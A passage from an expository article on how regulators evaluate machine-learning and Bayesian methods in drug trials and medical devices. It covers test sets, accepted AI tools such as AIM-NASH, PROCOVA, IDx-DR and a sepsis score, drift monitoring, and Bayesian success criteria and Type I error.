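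At the same workshop, Tobias Mielke, speaking for the industry, applied M15 to a Bayesian analysis of overall survival that regulators had rejected. The EMA's summary of the talk stresses defining the context of use, evaluating the model risk and validating the assumptions. None of these steps depends on how the company's model scored against other models.

### Objections to a single test set

A Bayesian can still object that regulators put too much faith in one test set, for three reasons.

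A small test set can fail to show which of two models is better. Suppose one model has a true sensitivity of 90% and another 85%, and the company tests both on 50 people who had the reaction. If the models' errors are unrelated, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one roughly a quarter of the time. Cross-validation is usually a better way to choose between them because it uses every patient as a test case. This is a strong argument for using cross-validation to choose a model, but it does much less to show that the chosen model is good enough.

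Another objection to independent testing is that the test set may not match future use. An old trial at a different hospital may resemble the next trial no better than the development data do. That is true, and the FDA asks the company to show that its test data suit the context of use. But development data can be just as unrepresentative, and calculating a marginal likelihood from them does not correct this. The objection is a reason to find better test data or to test in several places.

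The third reason is that setting patients aside for testing wastes data, which matters most for rare diseases. Suppose a company has records of only 60 patients with a disease and wants a model that detects it. If it sets aside 20 at random and fits the model to the other 40, the standard errors of the coefficients increase by about 22%. The test on those 20 patients is still as imprecise as the one on 20 scans from the older scanner. Bayesians are right that a random split is a poor choice here, and that using all 60 patients for both fitting and cross-validation makes more sense.

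But suppose all 60 patients came from two specialist clinics. The marginal likelihood covers more than a billion billion possible test sets, but all of them contain only patients from those clinics. If both clinics order an unusual blood test whenever they suspect the disease, the model may learn to detect the order instead of the disease, much as a melanoma model might learn to detect rulers. Neither cross-validation nor the random test set of 20 would reveal this.

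Small samples also make the prior more important. At the EMA workshop, two industry speakers recommended Bayesian methods for extremely rare diseases, partly because many conventional methods rely on approximations that fail in small samples. In the discussion afterward, participants pointed out that even "non-informative" priors contain information that can affect the results when data are limited.

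Testing the model on even a few patients from a third clinic would therefore be very useful. If the company claims a sensitivity of 90% and the model finds only five of ten new patients with the condition, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a model with 90% sensitivity would find five or fewer in less than 0.2% of such tests. The same test is much worse at confirming that a model works. A model with a true sensitivity of only 60% would still find eight or more of the ten about one time in six.

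The company can also test the model on new patients and still use all of them for training. It records the model's prediction for each new patient before anyone knows the diagnosis, scores the prediction once the diagnosis arrives, and only then adds the patient to the training data. The marginal likelihood also combines predictions of each patient from the earlier ones, but in this test the patients are new. Because the model changes as it learns, the score describes the updating procedure more than any one version, and the company would have to explain to the regulator which version it wants to use. The method is also slow, since collecting 50 patients takes five years if there are ten new ones a year. Until then, the company could reduce the model's influence by having doctors confirm the diagnosis with a test that does not depend on the model.

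## Machine-learning models that regulators have accepted

Regulators have accepted models that make many mistakes. One scores liver biopsies for drug trials, and another predicts patients' outcomes to make a trial's analysis more precise. Two more are devices, one that screens for eye disease and one that estimates the risk of sepsis. The four decisions differ most in what happens when a prediction is wrong.

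### Scoring liver biopsies

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In drug trials, pathologists score biopsies for fat, inflammation, swollen cells ("ballooning") and scarring (fibrosis), and they often disagree. In one study for the company PathAI, pairs of pathologists gave the same ballooning score only 56% of the time.

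PathAI's model, AIM-NASH, produces the four scores from a scanned biopsy, and these serve as evidence in drug applications. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts it for choosing trial participants and for measuring results in phase 2 and 3 trials. One central pathologist must review the biopsy and accept or reject each score, which limits the model's influence.

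The main study tested pathologists using AIM-NASH on 1,501 biopsies from three earlier drug trials. The reference standard was the agreed score of two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI measured agreement with this standard by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts near misses as partial agreement. The kappa for pathologists using AIM-NASH had to be no more than 0.1 below the kappa for pathologists working alone.

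| Feature | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Kappa without | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The model clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the features pathologists disagree on most, but the EMA saw no "net gain" for fat or fibrosis.

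The EMA also questioned whether individual pathologists were the right comparison, since trials commonly use a panel. PathAI responded with an exploratory analysis that combined several pathologists' scores for each biopsy. Pathologists using AIM-NASH did slightly worse than the combined scores, but stayed within the 0.1 margin. This is decent evidence that one pathologist using the model can replace a panel, though PathAI did not design the study to show that.

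The case for the model is weaker in mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis. When pathologists separated the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest, the difference in kappa was −0.042, with an interval from −0.129 to 0.036, so the model could be lowering their kappa by more than 0.1. PathAI argued that MASH trials mostly enrol people with more advanced disease. The EMA accepted this for biopsies after treatment, but noted that it was not fully true of screening, where pathologists must also recognise people who are not ill enough to join.

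One of PathAI's studies failed. AIM-NASH can colour the areas where it detects each feature, and PathAI required the lower confidence limit for the rate of correct colouring to exceed 85%. For ballooning, the rate was 87%, with an interval from 83% to 91%. Two of the three judges put the rate at about 95%, but the third put it at 72% because that judge counted some cells as ballooned that the other judges and the model did not. The EMA wrote that the study could not formally be called successful, but accepted the colouring because pathologists also read the biopsy themselves. That seems reasonable for an optional visual aid, provided that pathologists look beyond the coloured areas.

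On December 8, 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI drug development tool it had qualified (FDA, 2025). According to *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*, the FDA relied on evidence that pathologists using the model agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. In *A New Path Forward*, the company PathAI describes the FDA's context of use as enrolling patients and measuring results for accelerated approval, a faster route that relies on early signs of benefit.

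### Predicted outcomes in a trial's analysis

The model in PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment) can be wrong about every patient without biasing the trial's result. The company Unlearn.AI developed the method for randomised trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a score on a memory test. A machine-learning model, trained on patients from earlier studies, predicts how each participant would do on placebo. The trial's statisticians then fit an ordinary linear regression:

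Y = β₀ + β₁W + β₂M + error

Y is the participant's actual outcome, W is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and M is the predicted outcome. The drug's estimated effect is the coefficient β₁, which works out as

estimated effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β₂ × (M̄₁ − M̄₀)

The bars are averages, with 1 for the drug group and 0 for the placebo group. Suppose memory scores worsen by an average of 7 points in the drug group and 8 in the placebo group, so the drug seems to reduce the decline by 1 point. But by chance the drug group started out sicker, and the model had predicted a decline of 8 points for that group and 7 for the other. If β₂ is 0.8, the adjustment removes most of this 1-point disadvantage, and the adjusted effect is −1 − 0.8 × 1 = −1.8 points.

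A bad model does little harm to this estimate. If it predicts five points too much decline for everyone, the error cancels when the analysis subtracts one group's average from the other's. If its predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, the regression gives them a weight β₂ near zero, which leaves roughly the plain difference between the groups. Randomisation also makes the two groups' average predictions equal in expectation, however bad the model is. All this holds only if the model is fixed before anyone sees the trial's data and uses only information from before treatment. Adjusting for a prediction that used a blood test taken during treatment could remove part of the drug's effect from the estimate.

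A good model makes the estimate more precise. With *n* participants split equally between the groups, an outcome with standard deviation σ, and a correlation R between predicted and actual outcomes, the variance in a large trial is approximately

variance = (4σ² / n) × (1 − R²)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by 25%, so a trial that uses the predictions could enroll 25% fewer patients and be as precise as one that doesn't. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, proved that no other standard method using the same patient characteristics can be more precise in large trials, if the drug has the same effect on everyone and the model predicts the expected outcome perfectly. They estimated that trials could realistically enroll 10% to 30% fewer patients.

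A poor model lowers the trial's power if the company has already enrolled fewer patients in the expectation of a good one. Suppose the company expects a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual outcomes, enrols 25% fewer patients and plans for 80% power. If the predictions turn out to be useless, the power is only about 68%, so the trial is more likely to miss a drug that works. The Type I error rate is still 2.5%, so the chance of passing an ineffective drug doesn't increase.

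The EMA accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). It agreed that control of the Type I error rate does not depend on how well the prognostic model performs. It added statistical conditions, such as corrections for small samples and unequal group sizes. The agency did not endorse any way of building the model, and it advised companies to measure the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on data not used to train it.

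In Unlearn.AI's simulations, the predictions helped much less when the trial's patients differed from those in the training data. With a non-linear relationship between patient characteristics and outcomes, the predictions reduced the average squared error of the estimated effect from 7.73 to 1.85. When the patients differed, the error fell only from 7.65 to 6.79, although a perfect model would have reduced it to 0.82. In a simple linear case, the predictions added nothing to ordinary adjustment for the patient characteristic itself. The EMA therefore expects a company to justify using PROCOVA instead of the simpler method.

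Unlearn.AI also reanalysed an Alzheimer's trial of 402 people. On separate historical data, its deep-learning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcome. To be cautious, the company reduced this by a tenth, to about 0.39, and calculated that the trial would have needed 343 people. The confidence interval from 343 people was almost as narrow as the original (±2.04 points compared with ±2.03). But the reanalysis left out everyone who had dropped out of the study, which the EMA said would be unacceptable in a real submission. A smaller trial may also have too few patients to reveal side effects.

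PROCOVA seems to have changed practice only slightly so far. According to EFSPI's (2026) notes from a May 2026 meeting, European regulators see few submissions that combine several measurements into one predictive score, and not many that use machine learning to do so.

### Screening for eye disease without an eye doctor

The IDx-DR device detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor interprets the photographs, so the model has about as much influence on the screening result as it can have.

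The FDA authorised the device in April 2018 through its *De Novo* process, which is for new types of device that have no equivalent on the market but do not need full approval. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre set the reference standard from better images, without seeing the software's results.

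The software found 173 of 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4% (95% interval 81.9% to 92.9%). Its specificity was 89.5% (86.9% to 93.1%). The thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The lower limit for sensitivity is below 85%, so the FDA evidently did not require it to exceed the threshold, a requirement that the lung cancer software in the earlier example had to meet.

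These figures leave out 73 people who completed the study. The reading centre could not grade the images of 40 of them, and the software gave no usable result for the other 33. Patients without a result are supposed to be retested or see an eye doctor, so a failed test is fairly safe if the clinic follows the instructions.

The FDA limited the harm from errors by restricting when clinics use the device and what they do with the result. The device is for adults diagnosed with diabetes but not retinopathy, and it works with only one model of camera. Patients with a positive result go to an eye doctor, who can correct a false alarm, but a missed case isn't checked until the next screening. In the study, the software gave negative results to about 580 people, 25 of whom had the disease.

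The decision also created *special controls*, which, unlike guidance, are legally binding on later devices of this type. Manufacturers of retinal diagnostic software must provide a confidence interval for every performance measure and justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.

### A sepsis score that is not a probability

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a device from Prenosis, uses up to 22 measurements to give hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The FDA authorised it in April 2024 for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Doctors must combine it with other findings when deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

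The FDA's summary, in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, reports a test on 746 patients from three hospitals. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records to decide whether the patient had sepsis within 24 hours. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.86, just clearing the goal of 0.75. Prenosis also had to show that sepsis became more common from each category to the next:

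| Category | Score | Patients with sepsis | Share (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Below 12.2 | 7 of 232 | 3% (1% to 6%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 20 of 157 | 13% (8% to 19%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 101 of 276 | 37% (31% to 43%) |
| Very high | 87.2 and above | 23 of 33 | 70% (51% to 84%) |

The categories separate patients well, but the score is not a well-calibrated probability. Patients in the top category all scored above 87, yet only 70% of them had sepsis, and even the upper limit of the interval is below 87%. The developers had adjusted the model's output to match the frequency of sepsis in their own data. Instead of requiring better calibration, the FDA required a warning that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, which a busy doctor could easily forget.

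Like the predictive values discussed earlier, these percentages would be lower where sepsis is rarer. About 22% of the patients in the table had sepsis. At a hospital where 10% did, the 70% in the top category would fall to about 48%.

Two of the three test hospitals had also supplied tuning data, according to a table in the summary, although the summary describes all three as independent of the hospitals used for training and tuning. Only the third, which provided half the test patients, was completely new to the developers.

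The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low category, because a low score could delay treatment. It was somewhat reassured that none of the seven died, compared with 12.8% of all the patients with sepsis. But seven patients are too few to show much. Even if their true risk of death had also been 12.8%, the chance of all seven surviving would have been 38%.

### What outsiders can check

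The public usually sees much less than the regulator. For AIM-NASH, however, the EMA published its long opinion, PathAI's *EMA Novel Methodology Qualification Briefing Document* (2023), and the company's written answers to the agency's questions. An outside statistician can therefore follow most of the argument, including the study that failed.

Device summaries are usually shorter. The sepsis summary is one of the better ones, but it lists the subgroups that Prenosis analysed, such as age, sex and race, without giving their results. The journal article can contain even less than the summary on some points. The abstract of *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, gives the death rate in the low category as 0.0%. The FDA's summary adds the interval, which reaches 1.6%.

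Systematic reviews have found much larger gaps in the FDA's public summaries of AI devices. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the summaries for 130 devices. Of these summaries, 59 omitted the number of patients in the test, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in 2024. Fewer than half of the summaries gave detailed performance results, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested.

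These numbers cover only what was published, and the FDA may have received more. A company may have calculated an interval that its summary omits. But a hospital choosing between two products cannot use evidence that only the regulator has seen.

Accepted models report uncertainty about individual patients even less often. IDx-DR reports that it detected disease, did not detect it, or could not use the images. The sepsis software shows which measurements raised or lowered a patient's score and which were missing, but it shows no interval around the score. The FDA's order for sepsis software requires manufacturers to test how much the output changes when the inputs vary slightly or are missing, but doctors do not see the result of that test for their own patient.

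### Changing an accepted model

The simplest way to control changes to a model is to accept only one locked version, as the EMA did when it qualified AIM-NASH. A major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, might require a new qualification. The EMA has no procedure for approving smaller changes to a qualified method, so companies must document them in each application for a drug whose trials used the model. Locking the model keeps it from changing partway through a trial, but also discourages improvements.

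IDx-DR's maker had a protocol that defined which changes were large enough to need a new FDA submission. The FDA cleared one update, version 2.3, in 2022 after the company ran it on data from the original study. Its sensitivity was 87.7%, with an interval from 82.2% to 91.9%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing the data avoids the expense of another 900-patient study, but makes the data less useful as a test each time.

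The plan for future changes mentioned earlier, which the FDA calls a *predetermined change control plan*, has three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the sepsis software, a plan might allow retraining on data from new hospitals if the new version's area under the ROC curve on fresh test patients has a lower limit above 0.75. If a version fails this test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change that gives the device a new purpose, such as predicting sepsis in children, would generally need a new submission.

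The plan's value depends on the test it specifies. If a plan let a manufacturer try ten retrained versions on the same patients and release the best, the regulator would have approved in advance a practice with the repeated-testing problem described earlier. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a plan allows this. The FDA's public clearance records have a line showing whether it authorised a plan ("no" for IntelliSep, a sepsis blood test cleared in November 2025), but that line does not show what the plan allows.

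### Watching for drift

A model that never changes can still perform worse over time because the conditions it is used in change, a problem called *drift*. For example, a hospital might buy a new blood analyser or start ordering blood cultures for less seriously ill patients. The FDA's order for sepsis software requires the manufacturer to regularly check performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, assess the effect on safety, and tell users how well the device currently works. The special controls for retinal software, written six years earlier, do not require such monitoring.

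Monitoring a model's inputs lets the manufacturer investigate changes before any patient's outcome is known. For example, average lactate readings might jump on the day a laboratory changes its equipment. But a change in the inputs doesn't always harm the predictions, and predictions can get worse while the inputs look normal, so the manufacturer also needs to monitor outcomes.

Checking outcomes takes much longer. Suppose the share of low-category patients with sepsis doubles from 3% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital would need to follow nearly 400 low-category patients. About a third of patients are in that category, so the hospital would have to score around 1,200. Someone must also determine which patients had sepsis, a task that took three physicians per patient in the original study. Pooling data from several hospitals would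 be faster but could hide a problem at one of them.

### Updating a model with Bayes' theorem

Once monitoring detects drift, the manufacturer can correct the model, but a correction based on few patients may make it worse. Bayesian updating offers a compromise. The developers leave the original model in place and adjust its predictions on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

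The model stays the same when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The developers centre the prior on these values, so the model changes only as far as the new data justify.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for a group of patients, but 10% of them now have the event. The developers keep *b* at 1 and give *a* a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.25. The predicted risk rises to only about 5.3% after 20 patients with two events, but to 7.1% after 200 patients with 20 events and 9.5% after 2,000 patients with 200 events. With a wider prior, the predicted risk would adapt faster but would also vary more by chance.

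Some methods of this kind come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the developers give the original model a prior probability of one half, and share the other half among adjusted versions. They predict each patient with the weighted average of all the versions, and update the weights after each outcome. The probability that this mixture gives to the whole series of outcomes is then

P(mixture) = ½ P(original) + ½ P(adjusted versions) ≥ ½ P(original)

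The mixture's total log score can be worse than the original's by at most log 2, or about 0.69. Over 1,000 patients, that is less than 0.001 per patient. This limit holds for any series of outcomes, however the patients change, and there is no similar limit on how much the mixture can improve the score.

Jean Feng and colleagues, two of them FDA scientists, proved related guarantees for Bayesian logistic regression in 2022. They tested it on a model that predicts chronic lung disease from hospital records. Combining the original model with one they kept retraining raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.904 to about 0.925.

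The guarantee covers the average score over all patients, so the updated model could still do worse for a small group, or miss more cases at the cut-off doctors use. A change control plan would need separate tests for both.

Treatment can also distort the updates. Suppose doctors give antibiotics early to patients with high scores, and this prevents sepsis in half of those who would have developed it. The records then show fewer cases among high-scoring patients, and the updated software gives such patients lower scores. If doctors respond by treating them later, more will develop sepsis. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because the software correctly predicts what happens to patients under the doctors' current treatment. To estimate what would happen without early treatment, the manufacturer needs to know who received antibiotics, when and why, and must still make assumptions that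 the outcomes alone cannot confirm.

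## When a Bayesian trial counts as a success

A company that uses a Bayesian model as the main analysis of a trial must decide in advance how convincing the posterior has to be. In its Bayesian draft, the FDA gives the usual form of the rule as

Pr(d > a) > c

Here *d* is the true effect of the treatment, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the posterior probability the trial must reach.

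Suppose a trial compares a new blood pressure drug with placebo, and the estimated effect has a standard error of 2 mmHg. The company sets *a* to 0 and *c* to 0.975. With a flat prior, which treats every effect as equally likely, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg. The trial succeeds if the estimated reduction in blood pressure is more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 mmHg. A conventional test with a Type I error rate of 0.025 has the same cut-off, so the two methods give the same verdict when the prior is flat and the data are analysed only once, at the end of the trial.

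It does make a difference when the prior contains information from earlier studies, or when the statisticians look at the results before the end.

### Three ways to set the threshold

The FDA describes three approaches to choosing *a* and *c*. One is to calibrate them to the Type I error rate, which is how often a useless drug would pass. For a trial meant to show that a drug is better than placebo, statisticians set *a* to 0 and choose *c* so that this rate is no more than 2.5%. They can find *c* by algebra if the trial is simple. Otherwise, they simulate thousands of trials of a useless drug and raise *c* until no more than 2.5% succeed. If the trial has several endpoints, the 2.5% limit applies to the chance of a false success on any of them, called the familywise error rate.

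The FDA considers calibration suitable when a company uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive trial rather than to bring in outside data. Calibration may also suit trials whose prior expresses a lack of relevant information.

Another approach is to read the posterior directly. If the posterior probability of a benefit is 0.98, the probability of no benefit is 0.02, and the company and the FDA discuss whether 0.02 is small enough for this drug and disease. This can suit trials that borrow data from outside the trial. It requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew beforehand, because any exaggeration in the prior carries over into the 0.98.

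The remaining approach takes the drug's risks into account, most simply by changing *a*. If the blood pressure drug sometimes makes people faint, and doctors think that only a fall of at least 3 mmHg is worth this risk, *a* becomes 3. With a flat prior, the estimate then has to exceed 6.9 mmHg instead of 3.9.

A more ambitious version puts a number on the harm of each possible mistake, called a *loss*, and chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss. Let L₁ be the loss from approving a useless drug, L₂ the loss from refusing a useful one, and *p* the posterior probability that the drug works. Approval has the lower expected loss when

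(1 − p) × L₁ < p × L₂, or p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Requiring a 0.975 probability that a drug works implies that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as refusing a useful one. Someone who thought it was only four times as bad, perhaps because the disease is fatal and has no other treatment, would accept a probability of 0.8.

The FDA mentions the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments as possible considerations, but suggests no values for the losses. Patients, companies and regulators would probably disagree about those values. With a flat prior, however, the conventional limit implies the same ratio of 39 to 1 without anyone having to justify it.

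### One trial, three priors

The choice of approach matters most when a trial borrows information from outside sources. To simplify the arithmetic, the rest of this section measures effects in standard errors, so an effect of 1 means 2 mmHg.

Suppose the company has already run a trial of the same size, which gave an estimate of *m*. If it uses that trial as the prior at full weight, the prior is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation 1, and its effective sample size (its information, expressed in patients) is as large as the new trial. If the new trial gives an estimate of *x*, the posterior mean is halfway between the two, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√2, or 0.71. With *a* at 0 and *c* at 0.975, the trial succeeds when

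(m + x) / 2 > 1.96 / √2, or x > 2.77 − m

| Prior | Estimate needed in the new trial | Type I error rate | Power if the true effect is 2.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 1.96 | 0.025 | 80% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.77 | 0.038 | 85% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 98% |

The prior with a mean of 1 makes a small difference. With a mean of 2, a useless drug passes more than one time in five, and the new trial only has to show a fall of 1.5 mmHg. This prior gives a 97.7% probability of a benefit on its own, so the drug meets the criterion before anyone enrols in the new trial. It can fail only if the new results are poor enough to bring that probability below the required level.

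The FDA warns of the same problem in trials that test an adult drug in children. At full weight, the adult data would often satisfy the usual criterion by themselves and outweigh whatever the children's data showed. The agency therefore expects companies to give the adult data less weight.

The 0.22 is high because it is the chance of a false success given that the earlier trial has already gone well. A Bayesian could fairly consider the two trials together. If the drug has no effect, the two estimates add up to more than 2.77 only 2.5% of the time, so a company that always pooled its two trials this way would keep the false-success rate for the pair within the conventional limit.

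That defence depends on the company being unable to choose which earlier trial to borrow from. If it had run five earlier trials of the useless drug and borrowed only from the best one, the chance of a false success would be about 9%. The prior would look reasonable to a reviewer who knew about only that one trial.

### Calibration cancels the borrowing

The statisticians could bring the Type I error rate back to 0.025 by raising *c* from 0.975 to about 0.982 for the prior with a mean of 1, or to about 0.997 for the prior with a mean of 2. With either prior, the new trial would then need an estimate above 1.96, just as it did with the flat prior. The power would fall back to 80%, and the earlier trial would no longer affect whether the drug passes.

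Calibration also cancels the effect of a sceptical prior. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new trial needs an estimate of 2.77 to succeed. Calibrating to 0.025 lowers *c* to about 0.917, which brings the required estimate back to 1.96.

Annette Kopp-Schneider, Silvia Calderazzo and Manuel Wiesenfarth showed in 2020 that this holds beyond bell curves. Once the earlier data are fixed, any method of borrowing amounts to a list of which results in the new trial count as a success. In the blood pressure trial, the list that counts every estimate above 1.96 as a success has the highest power of any list with the same Type I error rate, whatever the size of the benefit. Statisticians call this a *uniformly most powerful* test. Where one exists, no method of borrowing that strictly controls the Type I error rate can have more power, including methods that borrow less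 when the old and new data disagree. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to use relevant outside data has to replace strict control with a different measure.

The proof is only about power, so it does not rule out other benefits of borrowing. The company still gets a more precise estimate of the effect, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.71 whatever *c* is. Some trials have no uniformly most powerful test, and the proof does not cover them.

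The FDA seems to have accepted the main point. It says in the draft that the usual criterion may not be appropriate for a trial that borrows information, and that it can agree with a company not to calibrate.

### Judging a design that is not calibrated

If the FDA and the company give up the 0.025 limit, they need another way to tell a good design from a bad one before the trial starts. The FDA suggests running simulations with two priors. The *analysis prior* is what the statisticians will combine with the trial's data. The *design prior* describes the effects the drug might have. Each simulation draws a true effect from the design prior, generates a trial with that effect, and analyses the results with the analysis prior.

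*Bayesian power* is the share of all these simulated trials that succeed. This example uses the analysis prior with a mean of 1. If the design prior fixes the true effect at exactly 2.8, Bayesian power is the same as ordinary power, 85%. If the company is less certain and uses a design prior with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1, Bayesian power falls to 77%, because some of the simulated drugs have much smaller effects. The lower figure is more useful for choosing the number of patients, since companies rarely know the effect in advance.

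The *probability of a correct decision* is the share of successful trials in which the drug really worked. The FDA compares it to the positive predictive value of a diagnostic test, and like that value it depends on a base rate, in this case how many of the drugs tested work. In this table, a drug either does nothing or has an effect of 2.8:

| Analysis prior | Correct successes if half of the drugs work | Correct successes if one in ten works |
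| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 97% | 78% |
| Mean 1 | 96% | 71% |
| Mean 2 | 82% | 33% |

For the prior with a mean of 2, the 33% in the last column is too low if that prior comes from a real trial. Someone who first gave the drug a one in ten chance of working should have become more optimistic after the earlier trial's estimate of 2. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the drug works is then about 37%, and 73% of successes would be correct. That share would rise to 95% if the new trial had to pass the 1.96 cut-off by itself.

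The choice of design prior can easily make a design look better than it is. If a company draws the true effects from its own analysis prior, at least 97.5% of successes will be correct whatever that prior is, because the success criterion guarantees it. With the mean of 1, the figure is 99%. This is a useful check that the software works, but it isn't evidence that the prior is reasonable.

The FDA therefore wants companies to try several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. It also asks companies that borrow information to simulate what happens when the new data conflict with the prior, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients. The share of simulated trials that succeed in that case is the Type I error rate, so reviewers will see that rate even if the company hasn't calibrated the trial to it. The FDA's advice on success criteria doesn't set a maximum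 for that rate or a minimum for the probability of a correct decision.

### Which error to limit

Many Bayesians think regulators have been limiting the wrong error. Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University and an adviser to the FDA's drug centre, argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that the Type I error rate is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, not the probability of making a mistake about a drug. In his view, a regulator who has a positive result needs to know the "chance that a positive result turns out to be nothing".

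Harrell is right on this point. The flat prior has a Type I error rate of 0.025 in both columns of the table above, but 3% of the successes are wrong in one column and 22% in the other. Limiting the Type I error rate to 0.025 therefore does not keep the share of approvals that are wrong below 2.5%.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, relays Harrell's further objection that tying Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates creates confusion, and adds that the exact effect of such calibration is unclear. In simple trials, however, it is fairly clear that calibration stops borrowing from affecting the verdict.

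Ji also points out that conventional trials depend on prior opinion too. To choose a sample size, statisticians must assume how large the effect is and how much patients vary, and they usually get these numbers from earlier studies or from experts. But errors in these assumptions have different consequences from errors in an analysis prior. If a company assumes too large an effect when it chooses the sample size, its trial has too little power, and much of the loss falls on the company. An analysis prior that assumes too large an effect makes a useless drug more likely to pass, which harms patients.

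The case for the limit rests partly on consistency. Suppose two companies each get an estimate of 1.5 in their new trials, but one company's drug passes because its prior mean is 2, while the other's fails because its prior mean is 1. European regulators expect a trial to be what Peter van de Ven calls a severe test of the claim that a drug works, and these two tests are not equally severe. A Bayesian can answer that the verdicts should differ because the drugs have different amounts of evidence behind them. That answer is convincing only if the priors reflect the evidence, and the company proposing the prior profits from an approval. Harrell's slides treat errors in favour of a drug as acceptable by definition when the reviewer shares the prior used in the analysis, which is a demanding condition.

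Reviewers can also apply the limit without knowing what share of new drugs work, which they could argue about for years. Of 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 will pass with the flat prior, 38 with the prior mean of 1 and 220 with the prior mean of 2. These numbers are the same whether half of all new drugs work or one in ten.

When a trial borrows from earlier evidence, holding its false-positive rate strictly to 0.025 effectively rules out the borrowing. Regulators could more usefully decide how far above 0.025 the rate may go and how good the earlier evidence must be to justify it. The case for abandoning the limit is much weaker for trials that don't borrow, because keeping it discards no outside evidence.

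### Looking at the data early

The threshold can still be disputed in trials that don't borrow if statisticians analyse the data several times. With a flat prior and *c* at 0.975, a useless drug will pass at least one of five evenly spaced analyses about 7% of the time. Lowering this to 2.5% would require raising *c* to about 0.992 at every analysis.

Harrell considers this adjustment unnecessary. A posterior probability calculated halfway through a trial is valid for the data at that point, and later data merely make it out of date. If drugs' true effects vary as the prior describes, at least 97.5% of declared successes will be correct, however often the statisticians check the data.

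The result again depends on the prior. Under a flat prior, a fall of 100 mmHg is as likely as a fall of 5, so the analysis does not discount extreme early results. A sceptical prior pulls them towards zero. If that prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate must be 4.8 standard errors above zero to count as a success at the first of five looks, compared with 2.8 at the last. The FDA accepts sceptical priors as an alternative to changing the decision rule when companies want to keep the Type I error rate down.

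In Harrell's simulations, a Bayesian design needed fewer than half as many patients on average to reach a decision as a conventional design with repeated looks at the data. Part of this saving probably comes from accepting weaker evidence. The conventional design had to keep its overall Type I error rate to 0.05, while the Bayesian design could declare success once the probability of any benefit passed 95% and the probability of a non-trivial benefit passed 85%. Harrell grants that anyone whose results cross the conventional boundary can be confident in them.

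The ICH's international draft guideline E20 is stricter. It covers *adaptive designs*, in which a company may change a trial partway through in ways it planned in advance. If the company uses interim results to change the number of patients, drop a dose or restrict the trial to one group, the ICH expects methods that control the Type I error rate. It also warns that the usual estimates may be biased, because companies tend to continue with doses or groups whose interim results were good partly by chance.

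E20 also describes a danger that exists wherever the threshold is set. It arises in *response-adaptive randomisation*, where a computer assigns more new patients to whichever treatment is doing better. In a trial of a useless drug, for example, 52 of the first 250 patients on the drug might respond and 48 of the first 250 on placebo, so the computer assigns 400 of the next 500 to the drug. If better general care has meanwhile doubled everyone's chance of responding to 40%, 160 of those 400 respond, as do 40 of the 100 on placebo. The drug and placebo have almost the same response rate within each half of the trial. But in total, 33% of patients on the drug and 25% of those on placebo have responded, and a simple Bayesian model that ignores time gives a probability of about 99% that the drug works.

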